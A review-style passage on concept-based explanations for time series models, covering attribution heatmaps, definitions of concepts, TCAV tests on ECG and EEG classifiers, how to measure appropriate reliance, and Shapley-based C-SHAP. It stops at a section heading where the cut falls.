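# Concept-based explanations for time series models and whether they help people verify predictions

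## Concepts, time series and what it means to verify a prediction

A time series is a record of measurements in the order they occurred, such as the voltage of a heart trace every two milliseconds, the temperature of a bearing every minute, or a region's electricity demand every hour. Models that learn from such records mostly do one of two tasks. A classifier assigns a stretch of signal to a category, such as atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm. A forecaster predicts measurements for the hours or days ahead. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe both tasks as estimating P(Y | x₀, …, xₜ), the probability of an output Y given all the measurements up to time t. Y is a label for a classifier, a window of future values for a forecaster, and a single number for a risk score.

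Deep neural networks typically compute Y from the measurements in three steps. An encoder turns the measurements into a list of internal numbers, a propagation step carries those numbers forward in time, and a decoder turns the result into Y. The internal numbers have no names, so they don't help a cardiologist or a grid operator understand why the model raised an alarm.

Explanation methods try to fill that gap. Concept-based explanations do so with terms the user already knows, such as "rising trend" or "prolonged QT interval" (the QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover). These terms are easier to read than the model's internal numbers, but it is less clear whether they help a person catch a wrong prediction or only make it easier to accept.

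### Attribution and its limits

The usual explanation for a time series model is an attribution, which scores each time point, segment or channel for its influence on the output. Developers tend to draw the scores as a heatmap over the signal. This works well when the model reacts to something local, such as one abnormal beat, but poorly when it reacts to a trend. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-SHAP for time series* that a trend spans the whole signal, so its importance is divided among all the points and not concentrated in any single point or short window.

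Suppose a model outputs only the slope of the straight line that best fits 100 evenly spaced readings, and the readings rise steadily. Measured against a flat line at the average, the first and last readings each contribute about 2.9 per cent of the output, and the middle ones almost nothing. A heatmap of these scores would be faintly highlighted at both ends, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the model compares the start of the record with its end. The scores are correct, but they don't identify the trend as what the model measures. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same point about scale and periodicity in *ConceptCF*, and add that changing one point can alter what its neighbours mean.

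Even when a pattern is local, a heatmap shows only where it is, not which of its properties matters. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, the hump in a heart trace that marks electrical recovery. The highlight could refer to the length of the QT interval, the height of the wave or its shape.

The team mainly wanted to know whether heatmaps reflect the model at all. They took 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 192,257 patients in Utrecht, each ECG condensed to one representative beat, and trained convolutional networks to recognise nine diagnostic classes. They trained a separate yes-or-no model for each class ten times, from different random starting weights, which made 90 models. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every class. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance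 and 1 is perfect.) The team then used 12 common attribution methods to produce more than 1.5 million heatmaps from these models, and compared them in four experiments.

- **Different methods, same model and same ECG.** Close mathematical relatives agreed, with correlations up to 0.96. Across families of methods the correlations were uniformly low.
- **Same method, retrained model.** For most methods the average correlation lay between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided GradCAM did worst at 0.29 and SmoothGrad best at 0.82.
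- **Scrambled model.** The team replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation model with random values, layer by layer. Most heatmaps lost all resemblance to the originals. Those from Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some of it even when nothing the model had learned was left.
- **Damaged input.** The team overwrote the 30 per cent of data points that each method ranked highest. With SmoothGrad's ranking, AUROC fell to about 0.50, and with most others to about 0.75. With GradCAM's it fell only to 0.92, so the model could largely do without the regions GradCAM had marked.

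These results do not give a clear ranking of the methods. SmoothGrad was the steadiest and found the points that mattered most, but its heatmaps stayed partly the same after the model was destroyed. Some of the disagreement between heatmaps after retraining may be accurate, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, as Arends and colleagues acknowledge. That hardly helps a clinician who sees a different heatmap for the same patient and the same diagnosis after a software update. Because each ECG was a single beat, the study did not test trends or rhythms across a long recording, where attribution has the most trouble.

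*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports more favourable results from its tests of GradCAM and Integrated Gradients. Deleting the top 20 per cent of features cut the model's confidence by 42.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent when features were ranked at random, and randomising the model's weights degraded the maps. GradCAM can evidently do well on one ECG task and poorly on another, and users have no agreed way to tell in advance which to expect. The same analysis assigned an average of 61.4 per cent of the importance to the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat. A cardiologist would welcome that result, but it identifies only a location in the signal, and the average covers only correctly classified recordings.

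Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explainability from 0 to 5 and put heatmaps at level 1. Concept-based methods aim for level 3, where an explanation names a clinical feature, such as "ST-segment elevation in V2".

### What counts as a concept

Jutte and colleagues noted in a 2025 paper that there is no agreed definition of a concept. The main disagreement is over whether a concept is found in people's vocabulary, in the signal, or inside the model.

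In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2017 to mid-2023 and found that "concept" was used for four different things. Symbolic concepts are attributes that people define in advance, such as "irregular rhythm". Unsupervised concept bases are clusters of samples that a network has formed, with or without a name. Prototypes are representative training examples or parts of them, such as one stored heartbeat. Textual concepts are phrases from a written description of a class. De Felice and colleagues use one definition, that a concept is a random variable whose interpretation is meaningful to people. Its value may be a yes or no, a category or a quantity.

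*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of sentences T paired with a set of objects M. M contains exactly the objects for which every sentence in T is true, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of every object in M. For example, if "the QT interval is prolonged" is true of only traces 2 and 4 in a set of five heart traces, and no other sentence under consideration is true of both, then that sentence and those two traces form a concept. They would no longer form a concept if M also included trace 5, whose QT interval is normal. For uncertain cases, the paper replaces membership with the probability g(x) that signal x belongs to M. The definition lets two people judge separately whether a concept is present and compare their answers.

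Other definitions start from the signal. In *ConceptCF*, Jutte and colleagues define a concept as a number, or a sequence no longer than the signal, that comes from the signal by a reversible calculation. The concepts together reconstruct the original signal, so a researcher can change one and still get a usable signal. However, a band of frequencies counts as a concept under this definition, and Jutte and colleagues acknowledge that it might not be meaningful to the reader. *Guided by Stars* (2025) lists periodic trends, abrupt changes, local motifs and statistical features such as amplitude, and uses Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements such as "the heart rate passes 120 within ten seconds and stays there for five". Patterns such as a slow deterioration are harder to define because they have no clear start. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for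 Interpretable Time Series* (2026) notes that a pattern's duration and identity may both be unknown.

Other definitions refer to what happens inside the model. *CENDRe* (2026) treats concepts as human-interpretable patterns that correspond to directions or regions in the model's internal representation. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformer models, describes concepts as interpretable computational features that the model uses. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) compares definitions and quotes one that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision.

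Counting only the features a model relies on as concepts is awkward for verification, because calling "rising trend" a concept then assumes what should be tested. A safer definition of a concept is a property of a signal that is meaningful to the signal's users and at a higher level than single measurements. Whether a particular model relies on that concept then has to be settled by evidence.

### Keeping a concept's meaning over time

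For forecasting, De Felice and colleagues distinguish instantaneous concepts from dynamic ones. An instantaneous concept describes the system up to now, and the model does not need to predict its next value. A dynamic concept has future values that the user wants to know and that can be inferred from the data. In their example, an engineer monitors a machine's temperature. Overheating, when the temperature has passed a critical threshold, can be an instantaneous concept. Thermal stress, the cumulative exposure to high temperatures, can be a dynamic one, since the engineer may want to forecast it to prevent a failure.

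The difference shows in an invented example where the threshold is 80 degrees and the hourly temperatures are 70, 85, 90 and 75. The hourly values for overheating are no, yes, yes, no. Thermal stress, the running total of degree-hours above the threshold, is 0, 5, 15, 15. A model might have an internal value labelled "thermal stress" that matches these totals for three hours but drops to 9 when the machine cools. Despite its label, the value then behaves like the current heat load, so an engineer who plans maintenance by it will plan too late.

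This model lacks what De Felice and colleagues call semantic alignment. Let Uₜ be the model's internal value for an instantaneous concept Cₜ. Alignment requires P(Uₜ = Cₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1, which means that the internal value and the concept coincide, given the measurements. A dynamic concept with internal value Z must also satisfy P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1, so that the two still coincide after the model has carried the value one step forward. Without this second condition, they argue, alignment could decay exponentially over time. In the machine example, a designer could forbid the update rule from ever lowering the stress value, because heat damage does not reverse. De Felice and colleagues also want the links between concepts to respect what experts know. If a dense network connects temperature, stress and wear, the engineer can read all three values and still not see how one led to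 another.

The paper argues for a design principle and reports no experiment, and a trained model is unlikely to satisfy its equalities exactly. Even a model that did could make inaccurate forecasts, because the paper defines Cₜ₊₁ as the value that the measurements up to time t imply, which may differ from the value that occurs. If the cooling pump fails overnight, a perfectly aligned forecast of thermal stress will be wrong even though its meaning hasn't changed.

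### Three checks on a prediction

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as the process of determining whether a candidate answer is correct. When a prediction comes with a concept as its reason, the work divides into three checks:

1. The concept is present in the signal.
2. The model used it.
3. The prediction follows from it and is right.

Suppose a monitor flags a patient as at high risk of a dangerous arrhythmia and displays "prolonged QT interval" as the reason. A clinician can measure the interval on the trace, and if it is normal, the explanation is wrong. If it is prolonged, the model may still have relied on something else, such as electrical noise from one make of recorder, and the clinician cannot tell this by looking at the trace. Or the model may have relied on the interval, but the patient has a bundle branch block, a conduction fault that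 lengthens the QT interval by widening the main spike. In that case, the long interval does not indicate the usual risk.

The kinds of explanation differ in which of these checks they could serve, even when they work as intended.

| Explanation | Present in the signal? | Used by the model? | Follows, and right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution heatmap | Narrows the search to a region | In principle; results vary by method and task | Rarely, unless the region is absurd |
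| Concept activation vector (a direction in the model's internal numbers that stands for a concept) | No | Yes, if the test is sound | No |
| Effect of trend, level or frequency on the output | Yes, anyone can recompute the property | Yes, by changing it and rerunning the model | No |
| Concept bottleneck (a model that predicts named concepts first and its output from them) | Yes, the user can compare each value with the trace | Yes, unless information slips past the concepts | The step from concepts to output, yes; the outcome, no |
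| Prototype (an example that stands for similar inputs) | By comparison with the example | Yes, if the model computes its output from the match | Only by analogy |
| Concept discovered from data | Only once it has a reliable name | Yes, if the method measures its effect | No |

The right-hand column is the weakest and matters most to Fok and Weld. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model computed) matters little for a single decision. In their example, a model draws a path through a maze to show that one exists, and the user can check it in a few seconds by tracing the line, regardless of how the model found it. They also collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, person and AI together outperformed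 either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the published studies into these groups themselves, so the pattern illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

De Felice and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that users cannot meaningfully validate a model whose internal variables do not match the users' own concepts, and that an explanation computed afterwards gives no guarantee about what the model used. Much of this disagreement comes from the tasks each side has in mind. People can check a maze solution by tracing the path, but they cannot check a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or of an arrhythmia at the moment they must act on it. They can then only check whether the concept is present and whether the model used it, so faithfulness matters a good deal.

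A prediction can pass those two checks and still be wrong. Fok and Weld warn of predictions that are "plausible but wrong", where the model errs for a credible reason. The patient with the bundle branch block is an example. To test whether a prediction follows from its concepts, Barbiero and colleagues suggest giving a person the same facts in human terms and seeing whether they reach the model's answer. Agreement shows that the person shares the model's reasoning, but both could still be mistaken.

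### When decisions improve and errors slip through

Researchers have often studied how people use explanations by asking about trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction between being willing to be vulnerable to another party and acting on that party's advice. One can occur without the other. For example, a night nurse may distrust a monitor but follow it because there is no one else to ask. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Error detection is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects.

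A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting those decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores correlated only moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425, or about 18 per cent of the variance). Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less, and one said they had to check because they did not trust it.

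Simple accuracy can also mislead. In an invented example, a monitor raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a clinician accepts or rejects each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong alarms accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |
| Error detection | 50% | 10% |

A study that reported only correct decisions would record an improvement of four percentage points, even though the clinician has nearly stopped catching errors. Without explanations, the clinician accepted 80 per cent of right alarms and 50 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. With explanations, the clinician accepts 95 per cent of right alarms and 90 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 5 points. The clinician now accepts more alarms but is much worse at distinguishing right ones from wrong ones.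 Someone who accepted every alarm unread would have been correct 80 per cent of the time.

Whether the change does harm depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The explanations led the clinician to accept 12 more right alarms and 8 more wrong ones, so they did more harm than good if acting on a wrong alarm is more than 1.5 times as harmful as ignoring a right one. The trade could be worth making on a ward where a missed alarm can kill and a false one only means a walk down the corridor, but accepting every alarm would be better still there and would require no explanations.

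Real results can show a milder version of this pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language rather than concept-based ones. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. Appropriate reliance therefore rose without any sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

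Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes in this way. Two loan applications may be identical on paper, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults, and it makes little sense to say that following the same advice was right in one case and wrong in the other. They would instead ask whether the person deferred to the AI when it was more likely than the person to be correct. The objection is sound for single decisions. Over many cases, error detection is still informative if it is reported with the share of correct outputs people accept, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

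Few studies objectively measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that did. They counted seven positive effects of the interventions tested, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices.

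## Testing a trained model for named concepts

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is the best-known way to find out whether a trained model uses a named concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they tested, for example, whether a network that recognises zebras responds to stripes. TCAV is post hoc, so the developer does not have to retrain the model, but does need access to its internal values and a few dozen examples of the concept.

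### From examples to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a classifier of heart rhythms uses "irregular rhythm" to recognise atrial fibrillation. The test has six steps:

1. Collect recordings that show an irregular rhythm, and a second set of recordings at random.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations of one layer, which are the internal numbers that the layer produces for each recording.
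3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets with a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each recording labelled as atrial fibrillation, calculate how the model's output for that class changes when the activations move a tiny step along v. This rate of change is the directional derivative, S.
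6. Count the share of those recordings for which S is positive.

Let f(x) be the layer's activations for recording x, h the rest of the network up to the output for class k, and Xₖ the set of recordings labelled k. Then:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

In a layer with only two internal numbers, the gradient ∇h for one recording might be (0.6, −0.2) and the concept vector (0.8, 0.6). S is then 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and the recording counts as positive. It would still count as positive if S were 0.0001. The score therefore measures how widespread an effect is within the class, so a concept with a score of 0.95 may affect the output less than one with a score of 0.7.

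### Why 0.84 means nothing by itself

If S is positive for 84 of 100 atrial fibrillation recordings, the score is 0.84. A score this high can occur even when the vector doesn't represent a meaningful concept. The procedure produces a vector and a score for any two sets of recordings, including two random ones, and random vectors can score far from 0.5. Recordings of the same class often have similar gradients, so a vector that raises the output for one of them tends to raise it for most. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is identical for every recording, and almost any vector scores exactly 0 or 1.

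The developer therefore needs to repeat the test, say 200 times, with arbitrary recordings in place of the concept examples. If 60 of the 200 arbitrary sets score 0.84 or more, a score that high occurs by chance 30 per cent of the time and is not evidence about irregular rhythms. If only two do, the concept has probably passed.

Kim and colleagues proposed a slightly different safeguard: refitting the concept vector against fresh random examples, typically 500 times, and using a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test is weaker than it looks because the concept examples stay the same in every refit. A vector for an arbitrary set of 50 recordings can also score consistently well away from 0.5 when it is refitted against hundreds of random sets.

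### Finding examples of a concept in a signal

Examples of a clinical concept that unfolds over hours are harder to find than pictures of stripes, and researchers working on medical signals between 2020 and 2024 spent much of their effort on this problem.

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, used hourly summaries of intensive care records from 47,296 adults. Their recurrent network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.798. They defined each concept by a rule that selected a stretch of a patient's stay. For a concept about anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, the rule selected patients with normal kidney function who received such a drug and later developed an injury. The comparison patients also developed an injury but had not received the drug, so the vector should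 represent what the drug adds. The team tried building vectors from the activations at the end of the stretch, the activations at every hour within it, and the change in activations from start to end. The vectors built from every hour generalized best to other times in the stay.

Mincu and colleagues included the concept "kidney injury" as a check because it is almost the same as the model's target, and it raised the predicted risk wherever they measured it. Antibiotics, a stand-in for serious infection, also influenced the prediction, but the painkillers did so only slightly. The linear classifiers for sex did no better than chance. Mincu and colleagues caution that this does not show the model ignores sex, since the examples may have been too varied or the time window wrong. They were more certain about synthetic data in which each of two concepts controlled its own label. For each label,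 only the concept that controlled it had sensitivities clearly different from zero.

Electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Specialists annotate abnormal events in them, and these annotations provide ready-made examples of concepts. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) used such annotations to test a seizure detector. They also built concepts from anatomy, such as unusual alpha activity (8–12 Hz) in one area of the brain. In a second model, which distinguished left from right fist movements, alpha activity in the right motor cortex had a significant positive score for "left fist" at all five layers tested, while alpha activity in the left motor cortex did not at any layer. This fits the physiology, since the right side of the brain controls the left hand.

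Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, criticised the one-minute examples in that seizure test because epileptic events are short and a minute of EEG may contain several kinds of event. They cut their own examples to the length of the event. Their model sorted EEGs into normal and abnormal with 85.1 per cent accuracy, and three epileptic patterns had significant scores in all four layers tested. They also tested frequency bands, using both filtered recordings and artificial sine waves as examples. Slow activity, in the theta (4–7 Hz) and delta (1–3 Hz) bands, was significant with both types of example. They used the bands only as examples for fitting a vector, whereas other methods decompose the signal itself and measure the effect of each part.

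Cardiology's diagnostic rules are an even better source of examples. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) used three of them: a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds for left bundle branch block, a sum of wave heights above 3.5 millivolts for a thickened left ventricle, and abnormal Q waves for an old heart attack. Software can measure all three, so nobody has to pick examples by hand. Each concept raised the output for its own diagnosis in nearly every layer of two kinds of network trained on a public set of 21,799 ECGs. The concept "female sex" raised the output for "normal", which the team partly traced to the larger share of normal ECGs among women in the data.

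The highest score comes from commercial software that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle from an ECG. The software reached an AUROC of 0.919 in 681 patients. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested it for nine concepts, with examples taken from the diagnostic labels of a public ECG collection. In the first of the network's four blocks, left bundle branch block scored 0.984 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.978 to 0.990), atrial fibrillation 0.974, abnormal T waves 0.964 and prolonged QT 0.922.

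These numbers are less decisive than the narrow interval suggests. The interval comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the numbers would vary after retraining. Lee and colleagues compared the concepts with random features, which had little importance in the first and last blocks. But they chose all nine concepts because doctors already link them to heart failure, and a harder test would have included a named sign with no such link. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the software.

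### Random examples, layers and entangled concepts

Even with a proper comparison, the score depends on choices unrelated to the patient or the diagnosis, such as which random examples are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the same model and concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

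However, the variance of the score often stops falling as the developer adds random examples. Suppose 20 of 100 recordings have a sensitivity of almost exactly zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip their signs, and if they flip together, the score jumps between 0.64 and 0.84, no matter how many random examples are used. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several smaller runs. For example, averaging 20 runs of 100 random examples usually gives a steadier score than one run of 2,000. They tested this on image, tabular, text and image-text models. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also treats the vectors as random quantities and includes a small time series classifier in its experiments.

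The results also depend on what the concept is compared with. When Brenner and colleagues compared frequency bands with one another instead of with random EEGs, theta remained significant but delta did not, and three faster bands began to score high in some layers.

The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained image models on simple shapes and found that "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next. The linear classifiers used to find the concept vectors were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer, so poor fit did not cause the reversal. The layers in between transform the activations non-linearly, so a step along the concept vector in one layer has no exact equivalent in another. On a scale from 0 (the layers split evenly) to 1 (all layers agree on the direction of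 the effect), average agreement was 0.841 for the shapes and 0.868 for a network trained on photographs. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23 per cent of cases for the shapes and 14 per cent for the photographs.

Their remedy is to test several layers and report the results for all of them. A developer should also discard layers where the linear classifier has low accuracy. In the EEG study, eye movements and background activity had high scores only in some of the later layers, where the classifiers were least accurate. Wagner and colleagues ignored any layer where accuracy was 70 per cent or less.

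Entanglement is a harder problem, because a vector can fit its concept well and still represent other concepts too. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model to find striped triangles in a dataset where the only red shapes were triangles. "Red" received a high score, but the model probably did not rely on it, because it classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, whatever its colour. In ECGs, bundle branch block also lengthens the QT interval, so the heart failure software's score of 0.922 for prolonged QT may partly reflect bundle branch block, which scored 0.984.

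One way to detect this is to be suspicious when the vectors for two concepts that should be separate point the same way. Another, which Kim and colleagues call relative TCAV, is to fit a vector that distinguishes two related concepts from each other. In the ECG example, a developer could compare long and normal QT intervals only among patients without a block.

Changing the comparison set can also cause new problems. In a skin cancer model, Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when random images were used for comparison. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when they switched to images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. But opposites such as regular and irregular blood vessels then had unusually similar vectors, probably because they shared the same negative examples. The team concluded that neither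 comparison set could support a meaningful score.

### Confounds and retrained models

A confound is a difference between the concept examples and the comparison examples other than the concept itself. If patients who received a drug were also older, the vector may represent age. To address this, Mincu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and deaths in hospital. Researchers can only match on differences that they think of and that the records contain, and Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that a missed confound could still produce a significant vector.

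Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, combined a check for one confound with a check for retraining. They cut 84 day-long ECGs into ten-second windows and trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, which it did with an AUROC of 0.976 on unseen patients. They took three concepts from the recordings' annotations: irregular spacing between beats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the time to a change of rhythm. At each of three depths in the network, they fitted 200 vectors for each concept and 200 to randomly labelled windows, then compared the two groups of scores with a permutation test, correcting for the nine comparisons.

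Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm, so a vector for "irregular" might just separate fibrillation from everything else. To rule that out, Jennah and colleagues refitted every vector using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results remained significant in the same direction. The team then trained four more copies of the network on the same data, with different random starting weights and batch order, and repeated the controlled test on each.

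Under their rule, a result replicates if it is significant and has the same direction in all five models. It reverses if it is significant in the original model and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other model. Any other result is inconclusive. In the table, a plus means the concept counted towards atrial fibrillation, and a minus means it counted against it.

| Concept and depth | All windows | Without fibrillation | Five models | Under the stated rule |
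|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing, early | + | + | 5 plus | Replicates |
| Irregular timing, middle | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus, 1 not significant | Reverses |
| Irregular timing, final | − | + | 3 plus, 2 not significant | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats, early | + | + | 5 plus | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats, middle | − | − | 3 plus, 2 minus | Reverses |
| Ectopic beats, final | Not significant | + | 4 plus, 1 not significant | Inconclusive |
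| Rhythm change, early | + | + | 2 plus, 3 minus | Reverses |
| Rhythm change, middle | + | Not significant | 4 minus, 1 not significant | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change, final | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus, 1 not significant | Reverses |

The paper counts three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. It counts "rhythm change, middle" as a replication, although the original model's result there was not significant. Under the stated rule, there are two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results. The paper also reports only one case in which three models contradicted the original, but its table contains two. Neither error affects the four reversals.

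The study appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, a general computing journal that does not specialise in cardiology or interpretability. Publication there adds little assurance. A reader can find errors by checking the table against the rule, which suggests that the review was light. The results for each model deserve more weight than the summary.

The study has other weak points. Ten seconds of signal may contain no information about how far away the next rhythm change is, and that concept accounts for two of the four reversals. With 200 refits from the same pool of windows, very small differences can become statistically significant, and the results for the five models give the direction of each effect but not its size. The paper also does not report how accurate its linear classifiers were, which would have helped interpret the strangest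 result, that irregular timing counted against atrial fibrillation in the middle of the original network. A model this accurate is unlikely to treat an irregular rhythm as a sign of normality, so the vector at that depth probably represents something other than its label.

Jennah and colleagues present the check across several models as new, but their comparison with earlier work omits Wagner and colleagues, who had already fitted ten vectors in each of ten trained models. Wagner and colleagues accepted a concept only if the middle half of the 100 scores lay entirely on one side of 0.5 and spanned less than 0.25. Their diagnostic rules passed in nearly every layer. This standard is more lenient, since a concept could pass even if two of the ten models pointed the other way throughout. Even so, all four reversals would probably fail it, because at least two of the five models opposed the others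 each time. The difference in results probably has more to do with the concepts than with the standard. A wide QRS complex is almost the definition of bundle branch block, whereas the distance to a rhythm change is only loosely connected with whether a patient is fibrillating now.

As with heatmaps, a test result can be correct for one model even if retrained versions of the model give different results. A hospital that uses a single fixed model needs a sound test of that model. But the result does not carry over to the next version, so the manufacturer has to repeat the test after every retraining.

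### From the class to one patient

Suppose a monitor reports atrial fibrillation in a patient, and its manual states that "irregular rhythm" scored 0.84, far above random vectors. The clinician cannot tell whether this patient resembles the 84% of recordings for which S was positive or the other 16%. The developer could calculate S for the patient alone, but Brenner and colleagues advise against using TCAV on single recordings because the results may be unstable. Even a reliable positive value would mean only that the output would rise if the activations moved further towards the concept. The clinician would still have to check on the trace whether the patient's rhythm is irregular.

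The score is even less informative about false alarms. Kim and colleagues calculate it over recordings that carry the label, here those of patients who have atrial fibrillation. False alarms come from patients who don't have it, so the calculation excludes them. The score in the manual would still be 0.84 whether the model's false alarms came from harmless extra beats or from a loose electrode. A separate score for past false alarms would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the next alarm.

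Mincu and colleagues came closest to explaining a prediction for an individual patient, by tracking how far the model's activations for that patient had moved along a concept vector over the previous 24 hours. In one case, movement towards the painkiller concept increased just as the patient received the drug and the model wrongly predicted kidney injury. A clinician who saw that might ask whether the prescription had led to the prediction, and look at the kidney tests before acting. In another case, movement towards the "antibiotics" concept occurred near the time of the kidney injury rather than when the patient received antibiotics, so a clinician who took the label literally would have misread it. Mincu and colleagues left open whether this information helps clinicians choose the right action or improves patient outcomes.

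## Measuring the effect of trend, level and frequency on a prediction

TCAV requires labelled examples of a concept and access to the model's internal values. Some concepts are simple enough to calculate from the signal. Software can measure the slope of a temperature record, its average level or the strength of its slow oscillations, then change one of these properties and run the model again. This needs no labelled examples, and the result applies to a single prediction instead of a whole class.

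### Masking one component at a time

C-SHAP, which Jutte and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The concepts are the team, and the model's output is what they earn. The method has five steps:

1. Decompose the signal into components, such as its trend, its average level and its fast fluctuations.
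2. Mask some of the components by replacing them with the same components from a random training recording.
3. Recombine everything into one signal.
4. Run the model on it. Repeat with other training recordings (100 in the experiments) and average the outputs.
5. Do this for every coalition, meaning every possible set of unmasked components, and calculate what each component adds on average.

Let C be the set of m concepts and v(S) the average output when only the concepts in S are unmasked. The contribution of concept i is:

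φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ C∖{i} of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weights make φᵢ the average of what concept i adds over every order in which the concepts could return to the signal.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from a heart rate record, and the only concepts are trend and amplitude.

| Unmasked concepts | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Trend | 0.50 |
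| Amplitude | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Trend adds 0.40 if it is restored first and 0.60 if it is restored after amplitude, so its contribution is the average, 0.50. Amplitude adds 0.10 if it is restored first and 0.30 if it is restored after trend, so its contribution is 0.20. Together they account for the whole change of 0.70. The concepts' separate effects, 0.40 and 0.10, add up to 0.50. The other 0.20 arises only when both are present, and the Shapley rule divides it equally between them. A clinician who sees only the two contributions cannot tell that the concepts interact.

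The formula above is the standard one, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give it in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The version printed in the C-SHAP paper lacks the factorial sign after the first |S|. Without it, the contributions would be 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to less than the total change.

Using a few concepts also keeps the calculation manageable. Six concepts form 64 coalitions, and running the model on each one with 100 replacement recordings takes 6,400 runs. If each of 90 time points were a separate feature, there would be more than 10²⁷ coalitions.

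### Raw signals and separate components

If the model was trained on raw signals, the decomposition must be invertible, meaning that recombining the unchanged components gives back exactly the original signal. Suppose a decomposition discards some fine detail, and the model's output for the recombined signal is 0.65 instead of 0.80. The contributions would then add up to 0.55, so they would explain the prediction for a signal the patient never produced. Jutte and colleagues leave open whether exact invertibility is necessary.

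A developer can avoid this condition by training a model on the components themselves, each in its own input channel. The developer can then mask a component by replacing its channel, and the components don't have to add up to a signal. But this requires building a new model, and the explanation applies only to that model. In the C-SHAP experiments, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

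*A Time Series Decomposition-Based Interpretable Electricity Price Forecasting Method* (2025) similarly splits prices into a trend and a "variation" component, forecasts each separately and adds the forecasts together. On American market data, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 12.7 per cent lower than the next best model's. However, its Shapley values score input features such as earlier prices, so they do not measure how much the trend as a whole contributed.

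### What the movement and engine models relied on

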